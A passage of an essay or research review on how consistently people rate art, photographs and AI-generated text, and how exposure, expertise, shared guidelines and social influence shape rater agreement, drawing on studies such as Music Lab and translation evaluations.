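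These raters differed mainly in how much they liked abstract art compared with figurative art, which shows recognisable things. The average rater leaned towards figurative art, but 28% leaned the other way. Two raters picked at random would therefore lean in opposite directions about 40% of the time (2 × 0.28 × 0.72). But most raters were near the middle, with fewer and fewer towards either end, so they did not form separate camps. A developer who split them into a "figurative" group and an "abstract" group would have to draw an arbitrary line between people with nearly the same taste.

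The 28% doesn't apply to art in general. In another dataset, 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, and their tastes were much more alike. A stricter measure counts only people whose preferences ran against the group's across all eight numbers together. By that measure, 9.6% of the LAPIS raters were in opposition, compared with 3.1% of the students. Knowing a student's own scores also improved predictions much less than knowing a LAPIS rater's did. Sample size doesn't explain this, because the effect stayed large when Higashi cut the LAPIS data down to the same size as the student data. The two samples also differed in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, and it isn't clear which of these mattered. A company would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether taste in art is mostly shared, depending on which group it hired.

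Students who went against the group on art were no more likely to do so on fashion or landscape photographs, so they were not simply contrary. In the LAPIS data, the model's description of a person predicted how much they liked abstract art, but did not predict their age, sex or interest in art. Earlier comparisons of age groups and countries left open whether the disagreement within each group came from stable individual taste or from error. For artworks, a substantial part of it seems to be taste, even though that taste has little to do with the usual demographic categories.

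People can disagree a lot without having opposite preferences. The joke dataset had the weakest shared taste of all the datasets, yet allowing for opposite preferences hardly improved the predictions. Higashi formed the hypotheses about the possible kinds of difference after analysing the first dataset, so the results need a fresh test.

Nearly all the items in these studies were photographs, paintings, jokes or other things not made by AI. Unlike a painting, which people look at for its own sake, a chatbot's answer usually serves some purpose, and it can be plainly wrong. Shared taste might therefore account for more of the variation in ratings of factual answers than of abstract images. For poems and pictures made by AI, the shares could be closer to those for art.

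### Asking the same person twice

There is much less evidence on whether people repeat their own judgements of AI output. The most direct test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which compares chatbot answers that draw on a user's personal details with answers that don't. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and chose between two answers to each. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%).

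| First verdict | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

With so few judgements, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the range would be wider if it took into account that only ten people made them. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Participants could also say that the two answers were about the same, and switching to that counted as a change. On the other hand, the researchers had picked pairs with large differences between the answers, so people may be less consistent about ordinary pairs.

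If 68% is roughly right, it affects how other agreement figures should be interpreted. Suppose each person has a fixed preference for one answer in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. They will repeat their own choice 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), and two people with the same taste will also agree with each other 68% of the time. So if two raters agree on about 70% of pairs, their tastes may differ, or each may be only moderately consistent. To find out which, researchers need to measure how often raters agree with themselves and with each other, using the same raters and answers. This study can't provide both figures, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

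Because consistency was low, the researchers tested their model only on pairs with a strong first preference. This makes the test cleaner, but it also removes many of the close cases, where private taste may matter most. A reward model that does well on the remaining pairs could still be poor at predicting which of two nearly equal answers people prefer.

There is somewhat more evidence on images. Tractinsky and Klimov tested whether people could log in to a computer by picking out pictures they like instead of typing a password. Participants rated at least 72 photographs from 1 to 10. Later, over up to three weeks, they played a game in which each screen showed two photographs from their top-rated fifth and six from their bottom three-fifths, and they had to pick the two they liked best. The 33 people who played at least twice picked the right photographs 76% of the time. When they tried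 to guess another player's favourites, they were right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses.

The gap between 76% and 36% suggests that much of people's taste in these photographs was individual and stayed stable for a few weeks. Some of the gap may come from memory, since players might have recognised pictures they had rated highly. The game also left out photographs from just below the top fifth, which would have been the hardest to tell apart from the favourites. Players who guess badly at a stranger's taste may also share more of it than they realise.

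Some of the inconsistency came from the rating scale. Several players said that their scores had settled down only after 20 or 30 photographs, and they couldn't go back and correct the early ones. People also differ in how consistent they are. Tractinsky and Klimov describe an earlier experiment in which participants rated 50 images twice, first after a half-second glimpse and then after ten seconds. The typical person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60, but individual correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.90. A panel with moderate average consistency can therefore include some raters who closely repeat their scores and others whose scores are close to random.

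In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. An AI system learned to predict each person's taste from most of those ratings and an interview. More than two weeks later, the participants rated 45 of the photographs again. The system's predictions were closer to the first ratings than the participants' second ratings were. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person can later.

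This could happen even if nobody's taste had changed. Suppose each rating is a person's lasting opinion plus a random error. The gap between the person's two ratings contains two errors, while a perfect guess at the lasting opinion would miss the first rating by only one. The typical gap between the two ratings would therefore be about 1.4 times as large as the typical miss, so a system that had learned the lasting opinion fairly well could predict the first rating better than the second rating does. The result does show that single ratings contain a lot of error, and that predictors can average some of it away by learning from hundreds of ratings.

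### When people use the answer first

A retest after three days assumes that nothing relevant has happened in between, which is often false when people are rating a chatbot's advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to study this. When someone talked to a chatbot about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asked them to rate the conversation. If they later opened an email that seemed related, BITE showed them the conversation again and asked whether they would now rate it differently.

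Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants re-evaluated 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Their ratings on a five-point scale changed as follows:

| Quality | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
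| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Trust fell in 32 of the 40 cases in which it changed, and people's opinions became less favourable on every other quality too. Random error should push ratings up about as often as down, so careless clicking was probably not the only cause of these changes.

But the numbers are weaker than they look, because a few participants may account for most of the changes. All 29 changes in clarity were drops, yet Gebreegziabher and colleagues report a p-value of 0.068, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The p-value would have been far smaller if the test had treated the 29 drops as independent. The same test would also give 0.068 for four people whose average ratings all fell, so the drops may have come from just half the participants. Only the change in trust passed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.045, and one such result in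 five tests isn't strong evidence. BITE also invited people to reconsider, and no comparison group re-rated conversations without having acted on them.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, until one of them explained that the policy had been repealed. Another, who had asked about a school project, raised the answer's scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several research papers and having more time to think. A third followed a chatbot's recipe, from a conversation not rated in BITE, and found that it was confusing in places and made less food than expected. The same person also said that repeated surveys had made them notice how often chatbots flatter, and that they had become warier of praise.

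### Which changes of verdict are errors

These cases differ in what was wrong with the first verdict. The participant who believed the chatbot about the policy had made a factual mistake. Other raters would probably have lowered their scores too if they had seen the same correction, much as the key in the cask showed those who had laughed at Sancho Panza's kinsmen that they were wrong. Changes like this should bring raters closer to agreement, as Hume expected.

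It is less clear whether disagreement about the recipe is error or taste. Someone who reads it may score it highly because it is well written, while someone who cooks it scores it low because the dinner was poor, and both may be right. Even if the same person gives both scores, neither has to be an error, because they judged the text the first time and the dinner the second. Ratings collected as soon as an answer appears mostly measure how good it looks. Two raters who agree about that might still disagree after using the answer, for instance because one cooked for two people and the other for six.

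The participant who became warier of praise had changed their standard. They would give a flattering reply a lower score than before, even though they had found nothing false in it. This change may be an improvement, if flattery makes feedback less useful, or a passing annoyance, and two ratings aren't enough to tell which.

A third rating would help distinguish error from a lasting change of opinion. Suppose someone gives an answer 8, then 5 a month later. If they give it 8 again a month after that, the 5 was probably an error or a mood. If they give it 5 again, their opinion has probably changed for good. One answer is weak evidence, but the pattern should be clear over many. People's third ratings will be as close to their first as to their second if the changes are only error, and closer to their second if they have changed their minds.

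Researchers could also vary the time between ratings. A careless rater will be about as inconsistent after a day as after six months, provided that they don't remember their earlier scores. If their taste or standard is changing, their scores will agree less as the gap gets longer. The three-day retest of chatbot answers can't show whether this happens, because it compares only two occasions, and neither can Abe and colleagues' retest of photographs. People played Tractinsky and Klimov's game eight times on average, and their scores fell slightly over successive sessions (the correlation between session number and score was −0.17). The most consistent third of players showed no decline. Players may have forgotten which pictures they had rated highly, so even the slight fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's taste was changing.

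## Whether exposure, practice and expertise bring raters together

Hume expected practised judges to agree more than beginners. Someone who has judged AI output for a year has seen more of it, has practised comparing it, and may have learned from colleagues what to look for. These changes usually happen together, but psychologists have studied the effect of repeated exposure alone.

### Seeing the same paintings again

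People tend to like things more after seeing them, even if they don't remember having seen them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In 2003, the psychologist James Cutting asked whether it helps to keep famous Impressionist paintings famous. He assembled 66 pairs of pictures, with each pair by the same artist and similar in style and subject, and counted how often each picture appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. When 166 students chose between the pictures in each pair, they preferred the more often reproduced one 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures.

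Publishers might reproduce better paintings more often. To test this, Cutting showed a later class the less familiar picture from 51 of the pairs four times over a term and the more familiar one only once, for about two seconds each time. Afterwards, 116 students from this class preferred the originally more familiar picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first group. If students had been judging quality alone, a few seconds of slides shouldn't have changed their choices.

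All of Cutting's pictures were by admired artists. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), Meskin, Moore and colleagues describe an experiment that also included paintings they considered bad, by Thomas Kinkade. For the good art, they chose landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings in class over seven weeks, some more often than others, and then rated all 60 on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, while their ratings of Millais did not change significantly.

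Another press release, the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, reports that more than 100 students took part, including a control group, and that Millais became more popular. The two accounts are compatible if the 57 students were only those who saw the slides and the rise for Millais was small enough to be due to chance.

The experiments suggest that familiarity can sway a choice between two works of similar merit, but doesn't make people like everything they see often. Meskin and colleagues think the students gradually noticed garish colours and stale imagery in the Kinkades, which would fit Hume's remark that superficial beauty soon loses its appeal. But exposure may also just strengthen people's first reactions. In *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable*, Pestonji-Dixon and Graf (2018) showed 115 people some pictures too briefly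 to notice, then had them rate these and other pictures for repulsiveness. Unpleasant pictures that people had been shown seemed more repulsive than unpleasant ones they hadn't, although nobody had had time to study their flaws. The Leeds experiment also used only one painter of each kind, so some other difference between Kinkade and Millais could have caused the result.

Meskin and colleagues propose repeated viewing as a rough test of whether art is bad. For a follow-up experiment, they considered the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, but dropped him when they started to like his pictures. If researchers drop every bad painter whose work people come to like, the remaining painters will count as bad on this test because of how they were selected.

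Neither experiment measured whether people came to agree. If every pair in Cutting's experiment had split the students 57% to 43%, two students chosen at random would have agreed 51% of the time. With a split of 48% to 52%, they would have agreed 50% of the time. The real splits were more uneven, but the example shows that exposure can change what a group prefers while its members disagree about as much as before. Similarly, a rater who reads thousands of chatbot answers might change their taste without agreeing more with other raters.

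### Translators and crowd workers

Expertise involves more than exposure, and early evidence on its effects comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. They compared ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. People had written three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines had produced the rest.

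Crowd workers scored the sentences from 0 to 6, as did six professional translators for each language pair. Another six professionals marked every error they found. Major errors usually carried a five-point penalty and minor errors a one-point penalty.

The two groups of professionals ranked the translations almost identically, although they worked separately and used different methods. Ten sets of translations form 45 pairs, and guessing would match about 22 or 23 of them. The two groups put 44 pairs in the same order for English to German, and differed only over one tie for Chinese to English. The crowd's ranking matched that of the error-marking professionals on 41 pairs for English to German, but on only 27 for Chinese to English.

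Both groups of professionals ranked all the human translations above the machine translations. The crowd workers ranked one of the human translations from Chinese seventh. They also ranked a German version, written by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as possible, below the output of two machine systems. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

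The crowd's scores were also much closer together. In English to German, they ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals scored the best human translation nearly as high as the crowd did but scored the worst machine translation far lower, as one would expect if they noticed faults that the crowd missed. Part of the difference in the rankings is probably due to chance, though, because each sentence had one crowd rating and three professional ones.

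The professionals agreed less about individual sentences. Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation, was about 0.5 between their 0-to-6 scores and their error counts, so the two measures ordered roughly three in four pairs of sentences the same way. Among the professionals who marked errors in translations from Chinese, the harshest gave nearly 80% more penalty points than the most lenient, and one gave more than three times as many points for fluency as another. They marked different documents, so not all of this variation was due to the raters. The group rankings were stable because they averaged out such differences over many sentences.

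These results come from systems that are now very old, but they support Hume on mistranslated words and phrases, which made up most of the major errors. Anyone who knows both languages can confirm a mistranslation by checking the original sentence, just as the key in the wine cask confirmed what Hume's tasters had said. Raters can't check a story this way because it has no original.

### Trained writers and other readers

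Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models from 2024 produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The writers then judged pairs of one human and one AI passage, without being told which was which, and never judged their own work. A group of 516 university-educated readers from Britain and the United States also judged the pairs. Readers chose the better-written passage in some comparisons, and in others they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation.

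At first, the models worked only from a prompt with 20 sample passages and instructions. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 authors separately. The kappa values in the table are the researchers' own. Some of the shares and all the agreement rates are calculated from their results.

| AI passages and question | Readers | Chose the AI passage | Kappa | Agreement rate |
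|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only: better written | Trained writers | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
| Prompt only: better written | Other readers | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Prompt only: closer in style | Trained writers | 29% | 0.58 | 83% |
| Prompt only: closer in style | Other readers | 51% | 0.10 | 55% |
| Extra training: better written | Trained writers | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Extra training: better written | Other readers | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |
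| Extra training: closer in style | Trained writers | 74% | 0.54 | 82% |
| Extra training: closer in style | Other readers | 80% | 0.26 | 76% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers' first judgements as a six- to eightfold preference for human writing, which sounds stronger than it was. Their odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds of choosing the AI passage. The ratio of 0.13 for writing quality therefore corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time, because (0.265/0.735)² = 0.13.

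The trained writers agreed with one another much more than the other readers did on every question. Most of the trained writers' votes on quality went to the human passages, while most of the other readers' votes went to the prompted AI. If their choices on individual pairs were otherwise unrelated, a trained writer and another reader would agree only about 47% of the time, and more often if both groups tended to like the same passages.

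Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among other readers to diverse tastes. Guesswork may also explain some of it, and can't be ruled out because nobody judged the same pair twice. But inattention probably doesn't explain all of it. These readers' kappa rose to 0.26 when they compared the best AI imitations with an original, so evidently many of them could do the task when they had something definite to look for.

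It's also unclear why the trained writers agreed. They may have learned to notice real faults, but they had attended similar workshops, and they would also tend to agree if trained taste is like a priesthood, a comparison Scott Alexander makes. They may also have taken more care because they earned $75 for ten judgements of quality, while the other readers earned about $15 an hour.

The results after the extra training count against the idea that the writers shared a rule of rejecting AI writing. They chose the AI passages more often than the human ones, and agreed with one another about quality more than before. The gap between them and other readers on quality also shrank, from 30 percentage points to 12, so the distance between expert and public taste can depend on which AI texts are being judged. The writers' higher agreement doesn't show that their judgements converged over time, because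 they were judging different pairs. Also, only three trained writers judged each of the 90 pairs, and each AI passage appeared in three pairs.

### Recognising AI text and judging it

Experience may also teach people to recognise AI writing. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 articles. Those who rarely used chatbots did little better than guessing. But the majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article. These five relied on typical chatbot words and on broader qualities such as formality and originality.

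This is strong evidence that experience can produce agreement, at least on a question with a right answer. Two frequent users who agree that a chatbot wrote an email can still disagree about whether the email is good, for example if one finds it clear and polite and the other is tired of the style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' results show how the two judgements can differ. They ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written. It detected 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of those produced after the extra training. When trained writers judged quality, their odds of choosing a prompted passage were about 7.5 times lower if its Pangram score was 1 rather than 0. Other readers did not penalise such passages and, if anything, slightly preferred writing that Pangram could easily detect.

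The trained writers may have recognised the AI passages and rejected them for that reason, or they may have disliked the writing without thinking about who produced it. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the writers' preferences, and all three stylistic features in the analysis accounted for about 25%. Most of the link could come from recognition, or from flaws the researchers didn't measure. Asking readers after each choice which passage they thought was human could help separate these explanations. If readers also dislike the clichéd passages they mistake for human writing, they are probably objecting to the clichés.

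Suppose most readers would rather not read AI writing, and over the years they all learn to recognise it. Given one human and one AI passage, they would increasingly agree on which they prefer, even if their ideas of good writing hadn't changed. Pairs of two AI passages would be a fairer test of convergence, because recognising AI wouldn't help readers choose between them.

### Criteria that change during grading

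Practice can also change what a rater looks for. In a 2024 study by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, nine people who build products with language models graded outputs and wrote criteria for automated judges. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they often discovered those criteria only by grading. When an output failed in a way they hadn't foreseen, they added a criterion or reinterpreted an old one. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

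Criteria drift can create disagreement unrelated to taste. Two raters might each grade the same 100 answers in a different random order, and both decide halfway through that an answer must name its sources. If 30 otherwise good answers name none, each rater will accept those they saw in the first half and reject those they saw in the second. They will give opposite verdicts on about 15 of the 30, even though they finish with the same standard. Regrading all the answers by that standard would remove this disagreement.

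But the two raters might discover different criteria. If one decides that answers must name their sources and the other that they must be short, regrading will make each more consistent but may increase their disagreement. With only nine participants, Shankar and colleagues' study can't show whether raters more often converge or diverge, but it weakens the assumption that people who think harder about an output must be approaching the same standard. Its findings also mean that raters' early and late verdicts may not be comparable, even within an afternoon.

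### Researchers judging research

Experts sometimes agree very little. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether the proposal one researcher preferred also scored higher with the other pair.

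Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ma and colleagues asked language-processing researchers to rank AI proposals. Those researchers agreed somewhat more often than chance, but they also often differed.

In Baig and colleagues' study, overall agreement fell slightly, to 49%, after researchers discussed and revised their judgements. Among judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be due to chance because there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage. When the researchers' scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points, agreement after the discussion was 83%, but on fewer than 20 comparisons.

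The final benchmark uses only 92 pairs on which a researcher had a strong and confident preference, and its estimated agreement is 77%. Some proposals therefore do look better to most researchers, including those who hadn't discussed them together. The 77% applies only to these selected pairs, and agreement on proposals in general may be different. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion were strongly confident, so most of the time the researchers were unsure, and other people could learn little from their preferences.

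Part of the reason is probably that the same AI had written all the proposals and an automated process had already filtered out weak ones. The remaining differences in quality may have been small, which lowers agreement even among good judges. The recorded discussions suggest other reasons. Baig and colleagues had language models sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
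|---|---|
| Different expectations about how AI or a method will behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the proposal confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the original question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading and missing knowledge together explain about a quarter of the disagreements, and Hume would expect practice and good sense to remove these. The 21% that came from different priorities seem more likely to reflect lasting preferences, since a researcher who values novelty may still value it after reading every relevant paper.

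The largest group of disagreements comes from different predictions, rather than carelessness or taste. One researcher thinks a method will work on future models and the other doesn't, so they give the same plan different scores. More practice at reading proposals may not bring them together, but running the experiment might. Their disagreement could therefore last for years and still be resolved by evidence.

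Experts also disagree about the quality of research written by people. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about 26% of them. If the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so kappa was only about 0.26. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%. Agreement may have improved slightly, but the papers and most of the reviewers had changed. Individual reviewers probably agreed less than the committees did, because each committee decision combined the views of several people.

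### Narrowing within a group, splitting from the public

Expertise seems to narrow disagreement most when experts have something specific to notice. Professional translators noticed mistranslations, and trained writers may have noticed clichés. Expertise helped much less with research proposals, where the experts had different priorities and made different predictions. The label "expert" is therefore a poor guide to how closely two people will agree: trained writers had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 on short passages of prose, while agreement among safety researchers was close to zero on proposals in their own field.

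The same expertise that brings experts together can also separate them from everyone else. If most readers enjoy a familiar phrase and trained readers learn to dislike it, the trained readers will agree more with each other and less with other readers. Overall agreement among the public may then be no higher than before.

Two ordinary readers agree about the quality of prompted AI prose 55% of the time. If half of all ordinary readers trained until they judged as the writers did, two trained readers would agree 77% of the time. A trained reader and an untrained one would agree only about 47% of the time, assuming as before that their choices are otherwise unrelated. Two readers picked at random would then agree about 56% of the time, barely more than before the training. Training everyone would raise agreement to 77%.

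That assumes that ordinary readers would come to judge as trained writers do. The studies of translation and prose compared different groups once, and people who like unusual prose may be more likely to apply to writing programmes. Regular voters on Arena are harsher than newcomers, but that comparison is also between different people, and it concerns strictness rather than agreement. To test the effect of practice, researchers could have the same readers compare a hundred AI stories over several months, and judge a fixed set of other pairs before and after. A second group could spend the same time reading without making comparisons, to separate practice from exposure. If the readers who practised moved towards the trained writers' choices without lessons from them, their new agreement would be hard to attribute to shared teaching.

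## How other people's opinions shape agreement

Raters learn what to like from other people as well as from practice. They may see one another's scores, write rules together, or read a language model's verdict before giving their own. Studying a single group, however closely, can't show whether its members agree because they noticed a real difference in quality or because they copied one another. Nobody can see what the group would have decided if its first few members had spoken differently. Three researchers at Columbia University avoided this problem by starting several groups from the same point.

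### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) investigated why hit songs are so much more successful than average and yet so hard to predict. They built a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by bands so obscure that neither of two pop music experts recognised any of them. Visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults from the United States, chose which songs to play, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

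The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. People in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds began with the same songs, all with no downloads, and the same kinds of people. Each world had about 700 visitors, and the independent group had about 1,400.

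The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 people in total. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

Both times, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in every one of the eight worlds than in the independent group. Different songs also did well in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues calculated the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Chance would produce some difference, since each world had only about 20 downloads per song, so they also split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and compared the halves. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did, and the differences were larger when the site sorted the songs by popularity.

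Quality still mattered, if we measure it by a song's popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Middling songs varied most in rank from world to world, while the best songs varied most in their share of the downloads.

Some of the effect may arise because other people's choices influenced which songs visitors played, rather than how much they liked them. Visitors played fewer than four songs on average, and at least half played no more than one. They couldn't download a song they hadn't played, even if they would have liked it. Paid raters usually have to judge every item they receive, so other people's choices can't affect which items they judge and might influence them less overall.

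### What separate groups can show

Suppose two songs are equally good, and listeners who choose alone split evenly between them. Any two listeners then choose the same song 50% of the time. If early downloads lead 70% of one group to choose song A and 70% of another group to choose song B, two listeners from the same group will agree 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09), but two listeners from different groups will agree only 42% of the time. If song A is better and 70% of listeners in both groups choose it for that reason, agreement will be 58% both within and between the groups.

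| | Agreement within a world | Agreement between worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses alone | 50% | 50% |
| Both worlds discover that A is better | 58% | 58% |
| Each world copies its own early choices | 58% | 42% |

Someone who saw only one world could not tell from the rise from 50% to 58% whether its members had discovered something or copied one another. Salganik and colleagues similarly argue that as people in a market learn more about each other's choices, they appear to share tastes more, and the winner's success becomes easier to explain afterwards.

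The earlier comparison of Brazilian and Japanese raters relies on the same idea, but people in two countries may want different things, so a lasting difference between them may not come from copying. Randomly assigning raters to groups removes that explanation. Separate groups can still reach the same verdict if one outside source influenced them all, or if they share a weakness, such as a liking for answers that sound confident. Agreement between groups is therefore better evidence that the verdict didn't come from copying within a group than that the output is good.

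Convergence also depends on how long mistaken verdicts last. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a follow-up in which 12,207 people used a similar music site, but the researchers had inverted the songs' apparent popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, however, suggests that if enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, they give others a reason to do the same, and that option may grow from a small minority into the lead. Copying would then only delay people's discovery of the better option. In Music Lab, though, the differences between worlds had become fairly stable by the end, and the researchers doubted that more visitors would have changed the results much.

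Copying can be sensible for the person who does it. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a traveller who picks a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city because the other diners probably know more. But a copied opinion adds no new evidence. Suppose each rater, judging alone, picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. If five raters independently choose answer A, the chance that A is better is about 99%. If the last four simply copied the first, the chance is still 70%, even though all five agree in both cases.

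### A single planted vote

In Music Lab, influence built up over hundreds of choices. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a single early vote on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote on each other's comments. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers chose at random which comments got a planted vote, so the comments' quality can't explain the result.

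A planted upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. If 5 in 100 readers would have upvoted the comment without the planted vote, about 6.6 in 100 would upvote it with one. The change is small for any one reader, but later readers also saw the extra votes, and the comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his website, calls this path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends on its starting rating.

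Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but more readers corrected them with upvotes. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested to MIT News that this would make sense if the site's users generally tended to be positive. Planted upvotes snowballed only for politics, business, and culture and society, not for economics, IT, general news or "fun". This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that people copy each other more on matters of opinion than on matters of fact, since jokes are at least as much a matter of taste as business news.

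Muchnik and colleagues attribute the snowballing of votes partly to readers who changed their opinion and partly to readers who would otherwise not have voted. Only changes of opinion could affect raters who have to score everything. Chatbot Arena's voters can't see earlier votes on a battle. Paid raters more often influence each other through the rules they share.

### Groups that write their own rules

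Researchers who collect ratings usually write guidelines, try them out, discuss the disagreements and revise the guidelines until agreement is high enough. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) ran this process in parallel with six pairs of researchers from their own team. Each pair received the same one-line definitions of what makes a chatbot's reply appropriate, informative and humanlike, then worked out its own guidelines for scoring replies from 1 to 5.

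Two of the pairs scored 50 replies, discussed their differences for half an hour, and scored the same replies again in a new order, repeating this until their average kappa reached 0.7. Both pairs reached it, but their agreement fell when they moved on to 50 new replies, then recovered more quickly than the first time. The other four pairs got new replies every time and never reached 0.7, which suggests that the first two pairs succeeded partly because they had settled particular cases.

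People in the first two pairs generally agreed less with the other pair than with their own partner, and the pairs' recorded discussions show why. One pair judged a reply's information by how specific it was, while the other counted its sentences and checked whether it was correct. The pairs also differed on what makes a reply humanlike. Two of the later pairs looked at the reply alone, so one that just repeated the other speaker's words could still get a high score. Two others read the reply in context and gave that kind of repetition a low score. Lee and colleagues compare such rules to common law, in which each country builds up its own precedents.

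By contrast, all six pairs judged appropriateness by whether the reply made sense and was relevant to the conversation, and the first two pairs agreed on it relatively well even though they had never communicated. One would expect this if people already share an idea of an appropriate reply and discussion only helps them apply it.

The researchers then gave each pair's guidelines to crowd workers. The table shows the average kappa for workers who used the guidelines of the last four pairs (pairs 3 to 6). The right-hand columns leave out pair 4 and are calculated from the study's figures.

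| Quality rated | Same guidelines | Different guidelines | Same, without pair 4 | Different, without pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Information | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Workers with the same guidelines agreed more on all three qualities, as the comparison with common law predicts. But without pair 4, whose workers agreed unusually well, sharing guidelines made no clear difference for appropriateness and information, only for humanlikeness. Workers who used the first two pairs' guidelines also agreed more about humanlikeness when they shared guidelines (0.19 and 0.30) than when they didn't (0.09). So the study gives fairly good evidence that separate groups can each agree on rules that are incompatible with other groups' rules, but the rules may matter much less for some qualities than for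 others.

A rule that a group has made up can still be useful. If everyone on a project judges how informative a reply is by counting its sentences, their scores will at least be comparable. But the project's high kappa would not be evidence that longer replies are more informative.

### Which disagreements discussion can settle

Two of the pairs in Lee and colleagues' study had to reach a set level of agreement before they could move on. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied when raters come to agree without being required to. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

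Workers first judged the texts alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, although some groups lost a member. The groups discussed each case in a text chat, and each person then privately gave a final verdict, which could be "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Workers also said why they thought the group had disagreed.

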